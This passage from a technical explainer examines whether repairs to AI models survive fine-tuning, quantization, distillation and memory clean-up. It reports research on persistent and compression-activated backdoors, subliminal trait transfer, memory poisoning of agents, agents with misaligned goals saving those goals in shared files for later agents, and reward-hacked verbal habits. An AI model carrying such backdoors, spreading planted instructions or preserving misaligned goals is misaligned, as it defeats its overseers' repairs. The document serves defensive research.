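Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods can be worth using. The methods often eliminate misalignment on ordinary questions and usually make it rarer when a cue is present, although the Hitler persona was an exception. Developers who know what the bad data contained can add the same formats and subjects to their tests. Otherwise, they have to guess which cues to try.

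## Whether later changes to the model bring the behaviour back

Owners often have ordinary reasons to change a repaired model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own documents, or a phone maker might compress one to fit a small device. The old behaviour may return after such changes, even though the owners aren't trying to restore it and wouldn't normally train on examples of it.

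### How training on one thing affects another

Fine-tuning on new data changes some of the same weights that the repair changed. Let *G*(new) be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and *G*(old) the gradient of the loss on examples of the old behaviour. This second loss is low when the model readily shows the behaviour. One small training step on the new data changes it by about

change in old loss ≈ −η × (*G*(new) · *G*(old))

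where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the results. In an invented model with only two weights, the gradients (2, 1) and (3, −1) give 6 − 1, or 5. Because this is positive, training on the new data also makes the old behaviour more likely, even though the data contain no example of it. The gradients (2, 1) and (−3, 1) give −5, so the old behaviour fades. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2) are at right angles and give 0, so it stays the same.

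In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to right angles. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Beyond forgetting*. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, their formula puts the chance of an overlap above 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, at little more than 1%. If gradients behaved like random directions, unrelated training would do very little to a repair. But gradients from real text have a good deal in common, because texts share features such as grammar, so only experiments can show how much unrelated training affects a repair.

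### Hazardous knowledge in a text model

In one such experiment, Dang and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Their methods were closely related to RMU, which redirects a model's internal activity when the model reads unwanted text. When they chose the direction at random, accuracy on biology questions fell from 63.9% to 26.8%, about the level of guessing.

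The researchers then fine-tuned the repaired models on between 5 and 1,000 texts. Wikipedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge, but a small number of ordinary biology papers fully restored it. The models are unlikely to have learned the answers from these papers, because the people who compiled them had excluded the papers used to write the test questions and filtered out related topics. A company could therefore accidentally restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning such a model on harmless biology.

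Training on one subject could also bring back knowledge of another. After training on five hazardous cybersecurity documents, the model repaired with the random direction answered 58.1% of the biology questions correctly. The team had removed knowledge of both subjects in a single round of training, so undoing the repair for one may have undone it for the other. The effect was much weaker in models whose activity the team had redirected towards a meaningful direction, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment.

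The failure of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles to bring the behaviour back is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. During unlearning, the team penalised any change in the model's activity on other articles from the same collection, which served as the material to protect. The repaired model therefore already handled such text almost as the original did, so further training on it would change the weights little. A customer's data would rarely match the protected material so closely. Dang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Łucki and colleagues and by Doshi and Stickland, in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks recovered unlearned knowledge.

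### Forgotten faces in a vision-language model

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used data less related to anything the repair was meant to preserve. They applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, to make it forget the faces of three public figures while still recognising seven others. They then fine-tuned each repaired model on 200 to 1,000 pictures from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that included none of the ten people.

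They conclude that this training did not bring the forgotten faces back and mainly damaged recognition of the others. This holds for most of the methods, but their full results contain clear exceptions. The table shows how often five of the repaired models correctly identified the person in a test picture. The original model correctly identified the three people to be forgotten 77.3% of the time and the other seven 81.1% of the time.

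| Method | Forgotten people: before, after 200 pictures, after 1,000 | Other people: before, after 200 pictures, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 46.0% → 71.0% → 32.7% | 40.6% → 79.0% → 60.1% |
| UNDIAL | 0.3% → 27.3% → 0.3% | 2.7% → 97.1% → 25.3% |
| WGA | 60.3% → 88.3% → 29.0% | 93.4% → 98.3% → 37.9% |
| Mmunlearner | 0% → 0.3% → 0% | 86.9% → 98.9% → 34.3% |
| HFRU | 0.3% → 0.3% → 0% | 99.1% → 99.6% → 45.7% |

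RMU's model changed even more when the team reworded the question as "Please identify the person in the image." The model named the forgotten people 2.0% of the time before the extra training and 77.7% of the time after training on 200 pictures. None of the pictures showed these people, so the names must have come from what the repair had left in the weights.

RMU and UNDIAL had also badly damaged the model's ability to name the people it was supposed to remember. A little training on any pictures may have restored this general ability, and some of the forgotten names with it. Much of the intended forgetting survived in UNDIAL's model, which recognised 97.1% of the pictures of the other people but only 27.3% of the pictures of those it was meant to forget. Hardly any survived in RMU's model. This explanation fits WGA less well, because its model had kept the other faces from the start. But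 WGA had never removed much, so there was less to restore.

Mmunlearner and HFRU give the best evidence that a repair can withstand unrelated training. After further training on 200 pictures, their models still recognised almost none of the people they had been made to forget and nearly all of the others. Mmunlearner changes only the weights that matter more for the faces to be forgotten than for other knowledge, and HFRU retrains the part of the model that processes the image.

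The results after 1,000 pictures are less informative, because by then most of the models could not reliably name anyone. Several scored exactly 14.29% (one in seven) on the seven other people, as if they could name only one of them.

The experiment also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that the original model, from before the unlearning, supplied the answers for the PACS pictures, so the repaired models were learning to imitate it. A customer's own data might restore less. Even so, the two studies suggest that knowing the new data are "unrelated" is not enough to predict the result. It also matters whether the new data resemble what the repair protected, and whether the repair damaged a broader ability that the new training could restore.

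### Backdoors under further training

Backdoors usually weaken under clean training, but they can also return. In the forum experiment on Llama models, pirate talk had suppressed a backdoor, which came back when harmless training reversed the pirate talk.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, followed backdoors through two rounds of harmless training. They planted them in three small language models that sorted sentences by sentiment. The first round used clean sentences from the same task, as an owner might do to clean up a suspect model. The second taught the models programming and mathematics, with some of the clean sentences mixed in. These were the attack success rates at the start, after the first round and after the second:

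| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100% → 70% → 10% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised for immediate success | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| BadEdit, a direct edit to the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan, designed to last | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

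For the first two kinds of backdoor, training on other tasks after the clean-up generally weakened the backdoor further. The one clear relapse was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the rate for a trigger that the clean-up had almost disabled rose from 4% to 17%. The team reports whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test inputs. If so, chance in the test alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but this is a single case. BadEdit's steady rate of about 50% is hard to interpret because the team gives no corresponding rate for a clean model.

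In P-Trojan, the attacker chooses trigger words for which the backdoor's gradient points in much the same direction as the clean task's gradient, so training on the clean task helps preserve the backdoor. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare words. The clean-up never reduced P-Trojan's success rate, so this was a failed repair rather than a relapse.

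People who teach a model a new task often mix in examples of an old one so that it keeps the old skill. This practice made the P-Trojan backdoor last longer. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a new task without the old examples, accuracy on the sentiment task was 80.8% and the backdoor worked 67% of the time. With the old examples, accuracy was 87.8% and the backdoor worked every time.

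### What rounding can do to a repair

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and often faster. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 different values, but one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. The simplest method rounds each weight *w* to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values:

*w*′ = *s* × round(*w* ÷ *s*)

where *s* is the distance between neighbouring values. If a repair changes a weight by much less than *s*, the old and new values may round to the same number.

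Suppose that in another version of the invented email filter, the words "blue lantern" activate 100 weights, and a message containing those words passes if the weights total more than 59. Each weight is 0.62 in the corrupted filter, so the total is 62 and the message passes. The repair lowers each weight to 0.57, which reduces the total to 57, and the filter blocks the message. The company then compresses the filter to 4 bits per weight, rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1. Both 0.62 and 0.57 round to 0.6, so these weights are now the same as they would be if the corrupted filter had been compressed without the repair. Their total is 60, and the message passes again.

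Either of two changes would have prevented this. With 8 bits over the same range, the values are 0.00625 apart, so the repaired weights round to about 0.569 and the total of 56.9 still blocks the message. A larger repair would also have worked, because weights of 0.52 round to 0.5 and give a total of 50. This is another reason to distrust repairs that stop as soon as the behaviour disappears from tests.

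However, the example is an unusually bad case because all 100 weights are equal. If they were spread evenly between the rounding values, lowering each by 0.05 would move about half of them past a rounding boundary, and those would each fall by 0.1. The total would still drop by about 5, as it did before rounding. So rounding doesn't necessarily cancel a repair made of small changes. It adds an error to every weight, and the repair fails if the errors add up to more than its margin of safety.

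How often this happens in practice would have to be measured. Dang's and Lin's teams did not compress their unlearned models. Fu and Gao's 4-bit result came from an unrepaired model, so it shows only that compression can strengthen a backdoor.

### Backdoors that appear only after compression

An attacker can also design a backdoor that stays inactive until someone compresses the model. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested defences against such backdoors in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. One backdoor depended on pruning, used here to shrink a network rather than to repair it. In an image classifier, its trigger worked 0.40% of the time before pruning and 99.99% of the time after the team pruned half the network. Two other backdoors depended on quantization, and their triggers worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits.

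In the pruning case, a test of the full-sized model would have found nothing wrong. Repairing a model before compression often failed too. The team applied each defence before compression, then measured how often the backdoor worked in the compressed model. Fine-pruning, a standard repair, left the pruning backdoor working 83.0% of the time and the two quantization backdoors working 84.0% and 8.5% of the time. EFRAP, a defence designed for quantization, reduced both quantization backdoors to about 0.6% but left the pruning backdoor at 99.4%.

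Yang and colleagues' own defence first estimates which class the attacker chose. It then trains the model on clean pictures of other classes until the best score for another class exceeds the suspect class's score by a set amount, which is meant to be too large for either a trigger or compression to overcome. For example, if the required gap is 3, and the suspect class "airplane" scores 4 while "frog" scores 5, training continues because the gap is only 1. The defence also removes the connections to the suspect class that changed most during this training. Afterwards, the three backdoors worked between 0.1% and 1.5% of the time in the compressed models.

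These were image classifiers with a small set of classes, and a language model has no single suspect class whose score an engineer could keep low. The lesson about timing applies more easily to language models, because anyone who compresses a model after testing it releases an untested version.

### Repeating the checks

Engineers should test the model again after each change, using the version that people will run. A company that offers a model at both 4 and 8 bits needs to test both, since a repair may survive one and not the other. If people use versions from partway through a long process, those need testing too. RMU's model named the forgotten people most often after 200 pictures, and a single test after 1,000 would have missed this. As with deliberate relearning, the engineers should also check that the model still works well, and put a clean model through the same change for comparison.

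Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of signalling a relapse that hasn't happened, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Engineers can repeat a suspicious test on a larger set of new inputs before they act. A few thousand extra requests take little computing compared with another repair.

A developer that trains models for its customers can run these tests after every training job. A developer that publishes the weights can't test most of the altered copies, because it will never see them. Before release, it can try the most likely changes itself by compressing the model to the common formats and fine-tuning copies on harmless data. That data should include subjects close to what the repair removed, since fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers exposed a weakness that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not.

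## Whether corruption returns from data, other models or stored memory

A developer can test a repaired model for relapse after fine-tuning and compression, which both alter its weights, and still see the old behaviour return. The source may be outside the model, in training data, another model's outputs or notes that the system saved for itself. Repairing the weights does not prevent this kind of return, which is called reinfection.

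### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in widely used models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them clustered in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

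The prompt asked for playful language, which alone might explain this. OpenAI also found a fault in one of the reward signals, the scores that guide reinforcement learning. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the words.

Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to almost 0.06%.

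### From rewarded answers to training data

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop could then spread the habit further, because developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became training examples, and the examples strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

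An invented calculation shows how quickly such a loop can work. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and the selection of training examples is three times as likely to keep an answer that does. The odds of a goblin then triple in each round:

odds (next model) = 3 × odds (current model)

If each model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, the share rises from 1% to 2.9%, then 8.3%, then 21.4%. If the engineers correct the selection after the second round, the share stops growing but stays at 8.3%, because the existing examples still contain goblins at that rate. To reduce it, the engineers have to clean the data as well as fix the reward.

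The order of events in the real case is consistent with this. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, even without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so removing the prompt from the product did not remove the model's tendency to mention goblins.

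Some parts of this account are better supported than others. OpenAI directly measured what the reward favoured, and such a reward does push a model in that direction. The claim that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations is inferred from the parallel rise, which a second, unnoticed incentive could also have caused. The effect of the reused answers is even less certain, because OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's data but does not report training two otherwise identical models, one with those examples and one without. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies how habits spread between contexts in a more controlled way. Its experimenters deliberately created a goblin habit, using answers from a small model told to play a nerdy mentor and always mention a goblin.

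Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It appeared twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

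The stopgap suppresses the habit without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without it. The repairs at the source should last longer, but OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after them. These repairs also relied on the habit being easy to find. Even here, a word filter needed care because most mentions of frogs in the data were legitimate, and no comparable list of words would identify flattery or subtly insecure code.

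### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can fail completely when the data contain no visible sign of the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experimenters give one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

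Later work extends the effect beyond favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. In a test with 30 colours, the transfers between colours formed clusters. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's trait might therefore miss a related one.

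The teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using OLMo and Qwen models. The table compares how often each student and its untrained base model named the animal. Each student's rate comes from 5,000 answers.

| Teacher and student | Cat: base, student | Dog: base, student | Tiger: base, student |
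|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 2.0%, 1.2% | 10.1%, 5.2% | 8.4%, 2.6% |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.5%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 13.2% | 11.3%, 6.2% |

Four of the six rates fell, and the other two rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The experimenters concluded that the traits had not transferred.

The need for a shared base makes sense if the trait travels as a direction in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that, according to Blank and colleagues, the teacher's instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to that activity. The student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. Let *v* be the teacher's vector and *u* the student's, which starts at zero. For small changes, adding a vector shifts the model's output by *J* times that vector, where *J* is a matrix that depends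 on the weights. A student trained to match the teacher reduces ‖*Ju* − *Jv*‖², so its first step points along *J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap of this step with the teacher's vector is

*v* · (*J*ᵀ*Jv*) = ‖*Jv*‖²

which cannot be negative. Unless *v* has no effect at all on the numbers that the teacher writes, copying those numbers moves the student towards *v*, and *v* also produces the liking for cats. A student with different weights has a different *J*, and the same vector would have no particular connection with cats in its activity.

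Perhaps only a small part of the data carries the signal. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, traced it to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly prevented the transfer. But finding them requires knowing which traits to compare, which a developer worried about an unknown trait would not know.

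Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. If that is right, training all of a model's weights may carry much less risk. This is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

Until this question is settled, a developer who has repaired a model should avoid training it on the outputs of an unrepaired model from the same base, even after removing every suspicious example. Using a teacher from another model family, or distilling the repaired model into a network with new random weights, would be safer against this particular effect. Neither would stop a student from copying bad behaviour that appears openly in the data. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins, for example, could come from the visible creature words in its data, without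 any subliminal learning.

### Bad instructions in an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, often over many sessions. Many agents save notes and records of past work outside the model, then look some of them up when a new request arrives. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, write the agent's output as

*y* = *f*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *M*))

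where *q* is the request, *M* is everything in memory, *R*(*q*, *M*) is the part that the agent retrieves for this request, and *f* is the model. Starting a new session leaves *M* as it was. So does replacing a corrupted model with a clean one, which changes only *f*. If *M* contains a bad instruction, the clean model will read it as soon as a request retrieves it.

Companies have already tried to exploit this. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts to plant lasting promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants, mostly behind web buttons that offered to summarise a page. The attempts came from 31 real companies, in fields that included health and finance. Microsoft counted attempts found in links, so its figures don't measure how many assistants' memories changed. The attempts worked better on some assistants than others, and in several cases Microsoft could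 no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider a full reset if they have clicked on a suspicious link.

In laboratory tests, poisoned memories often corrupt AI agents. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates between 55% and 67%, although the agents answered at least 91% of ordinary questions correctly. With a defence that sanitises the memory, the rate was 27% overall, ranging from 8% at the first of three difficulty levels to 37% at the third. Agents that stored incoming text intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened the planted content somewhat, and breaking the text into separate facts weakened it more.

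An agent can also corrupt its own later work without an attacker. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 cases during training in which an unreleased model's summaries of its progress acted as improper instructions to its later self. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Das and colleagues with agents whose system prompts had given them misaligned goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the experimenters switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Replacing the model and clearing its official memory would not have removed those copies.

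### Deleting the original and its descendants

A saved item rarely exists in only one place, because the agent may summarise it, index it for searching, or combine it with other notes into a general lesson. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what remains when a user deletes only the original record.

In one experiment, researchers gave an agent an invented secret code, let the memory system produce a summary, and then deleted the record containing the code. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, one direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. The matched agents never produced it. When the researchers also deleted every summary based on the record and rebuilt them from the remaining records, they never recovered the code.

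The summaries in this test joined the original records together, so they still contained the code. In a second, more informative test, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. A search for the complete code would have found nothing to delete, but three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model recovered the full code, but the models still revealed the other two parts.

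The scoring program also missed codes that the models had recovered. In one set of tests, it counted none for Mistral or Phi-3, although 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's contained one. The program checked a different place from the one where the instructions told the models to put the answer. An engineer who relied on the official score would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

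Saleh and colleagues tested codes rather than bad instructions, using fairly small models and complete records of which sources each summary came from. They showed that deleted content can return through material derived from it, but did not measure how often a deleted instruction would change an agent's behaviour.

Harmful learned procedures can also affect the procedures built from them. Lin and colleagues' survey, whose authors mostly work for the memory-software company MemTensor, describes a study of agents that turn past tasks into reusable skills and build new skills from old ones. Deleting the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

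The survey lists places where a deleted item can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons, shared stores and audit records. Recovery must also cover active plans and cached working state, because a running agent may keep using them after the stored record is gone. Shared copies need particular attention because another agent may read one and save the item again.

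Thorough deletion can destroy a lot of useful memory. The survey's example is LinEra, which makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. When the model had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Owners can therefore lose much less useful memory in a later clean-up if, from the start, they limit each summary to a few turns and record its sources.

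### Finding the entries responsible

Before deleting anything, an owner has to find it, and often the first sign is a harmful action whose cause is unknown. MemAudit replays the event with one retrieved memory removed at a time and calculates

influence of a memory = harm with it − harm without it

It combines this with a second score, which is high for entries that contradict similar ones, and deletes the entries that rank highest. Tan and colleagues tested it on agents in which poisoned entries made up 15% or 20% of the memory. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 70.0% to 0% on question answering and from 83.3% to 0% on a reasoning task. Deleting the same number of entries at random did not lower the rates, which were 74.0% and 87.3%. With DeepSeek, 10% of the question-answering attacks still succeeded.

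Replay can fail when several memories support the same bad behaviour. If either of two entries is enough to cause the harm, removing one changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that the method reaches a limit when poisoned entries become dense. They also retested the agents on the same tasks that had revealed the harm. If none of those tasks retrieved a particular planted instruction, it would have caused no harmful event to replay, and only the second score could have found it.

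An owner who knows where each memory came from can remove such dormant entries before they do harm. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of recovering a poisoned memory store. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to doing nothing, because the scanner looked for signs of known attacks and the planted entries were plausible false statements. The result favours memorywire's own format, which records the source of each entry, but the gap is very large.

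Knowing a memory's source helps less when the bad instruction is part of a genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method in the comparison could remove such an instruction without destroying the useful fact stored with it, so memorywire sets these entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones. It lists the entanglement of useful and harmful content among the main difficulties.

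The order of the work also matters, because an agent that keeps running during a clean-up can undo it. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, Qwen had just revealed a deleted code in 76 cases. When it saved nothing, it revealed the code again in a new session in 64 of them. When it was free to save the code, it did so in all 76. The other two models did not show this effect consistently. It is still safer to stop the agent from saving anything until the engineers have removed the bad entries and any entries derived from them. They should also block the web page, document or other agent that supplied the instruction, or the agent may read it again.

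If the owner knows when the corruption began, they can restore a copy of the whole memory saved before then instead of searching for individual corrupted entries. This discards everything useful that the agent has learned since the copy was saved, and can bring back information that a user later asked to delete. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 provided any way to return to an earlier state. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took. Restoring the memory also does not reverse what the agent has already done with it, such as sending an email or making a payment.

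## Whether a check can show that nothing remains

An engineer cleaning up an agent's memory can search the files for a planted instruction, but a model's weights contain no text to search. The usual software check of comparing a system with a good copy seldom helps either, because two uncorrupted models rarely have the same weights. The engineer has to infer what remains from the model's answers and internal activity, which is easiest when the engineer knows what to look for.

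### Changing one stored fact

Model editing targets a particular fact. The best-known method is ROME, or rank-one model editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Across 1,000 statements, scrambling the subject's name inside the model lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's original activity one piece at a time. Restoring a single piece, at layer 15 and the last part of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

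This suggested that a weight matrix *W* in the middle layers works like a lookup table. The subject's name produces a pattern of activity *k*, called the key. Multiplying the key by *W* gives another pattern *v*, the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value *v*′ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

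*W*′ = *W* + Λ × (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*′ − *Wk*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse helps limit how much the change affects them. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*′.

In an invented example that leaves out *C*, the key is (1, 0), its present value is (3, 1) and the new value is (1, 4). The edit adds (−2, 3) to the output for that key. It adds nothing for a subject with the key (0, 1), because that key is at right angles to the first. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 of the change, so an edit can also change the output for subjects with similar keys.

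### The usual checks on an edit

Researchers normally check an edit by asking the model the edited question, a rewording of it, questions about related facts that should have stayed the same, and questions about unrelated facts. After the Space Needle edit, for instance, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one for the edited question and its paraphrases, and how often the old, correct answer was still more probable for neighbouring subjects.

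| Check | Before the edit | After ROME | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| Neighbouring subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |

Fine-tuning passed the first check perfectly but badly damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects. The check on unrelated facts would have missed this damage. On another dataset, accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after each of seven editing methods, including fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues point out that damage is most likely among facts about related subjects, which a random sample rarely includes.

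A model can also pass these tests while still giving the old answer a high probability, such as 40% against 50% for the new one. After ROME, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited question but only 62.7 points on paraphrases. The old answer could therefore still be more probable on paraphrases than their 96.4% pass rate suggests.

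The edit also works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, because the model stores that association separately. A tester checking whether a fact is gone therefore has to ask about it in both directions.

### "Deleted" facts that were still there

Developers can also use editing to delete a fact, by making the model give an empty reply in its place. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether this works on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They counted a deletion as a failure if an attacker could produce a list of 20 candidate answers that included the true one. They reasoned that someone whose phone number appears in a list of even ten candidates has little privacy left.

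The edits had passed the usual checks. ROME raised the probability of the empty reply by over 99% of the possible gain and reduced accuracy on random other facts by less than one percentage point. Yet attackers recovered the answer 38% of the time when they could read the model's internal activity and 29% of the time when they could only send prompts. With access to internal activity, they succeeded 18% of the time using a single candidate answer. With MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, the recovery rate on another set of facts reached 89%.

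The internal attacks succeeded because the old answer often became likely in the middle layers and faded only near the final layers. Patil and colleagues therefore designed a deletion method that also acts on the middle layers, which cut the internal attacks' success rate from 38% to 2.4%. The prompt-based attack still worked 28% of the time, and none of their defences stopped every attack.

Some of the recovered answers may have been guesses. Twenty attempts at a country or a profession will sometimes include the right one, and Patil and colleagues had no version of GPT-J that had never learned the facts to use as a comparison. But guessing does not explain why the deletion aimed at the middle layers reduced recovery so much. The split-fact test, which retrains a model on some deleted facts and asks about others, later gave a similar result for unlearning.

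### Detecting and reversing edits

An attacker can also use model-editing methods to plant a lie, so the owner may want to know which facts have been changed. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) detect edited facts from a model's internal activity and the probabilities of its answers. They were reliable across two models, four editing techniques and two datasets, even when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. But they judge one fact at a time, and an owner who doesn't suspect a particular fact can't check every fact. The paper leaves open how to tell whether a model has been edited at all.

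*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines the weights instead. ROME adds a single direction to one matrix, which leaves a detectable trace. The experimenters could infer the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, with high accuracy. They could also restore the original answers by rebuilding the matrix without its strongest components, and they needed neither the original weights nor any record of the edit.

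If the original answer can be restored from the edited weights, an owner whose model contains planted lies may be able to undo them, but an owner who used an edit to delete something has only hidden it.

A real model may contain legitimate edits too, such as an update to the name of a prime minister. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to undo chosen edits and keep the rest, again with only the edited model to work from. It assumes a detector has already found the edits to reverse. The engineer does not know what the other edits are, so cannot directly check that they survived.

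### What random testing can cover

With a planted backdoor, the engineer may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. One might hope to find it by trying enough inputs. Suppose the trigger is three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possibilities is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Trying every combination would take about 4,000 years at a thousand tests a second. A million random attempts would have a one in 125 million chance of including the right one.

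Random tests are much better at estimating how often a model misbehaves on ordinary requests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1%.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt that the tester sampled. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, a test of 3,000 such requests has a 0.3% chance of including it. The tests also have to be independent. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers but covers only 100 questions, and perhaps none of them resembles the prompt that brings the behaviour out.

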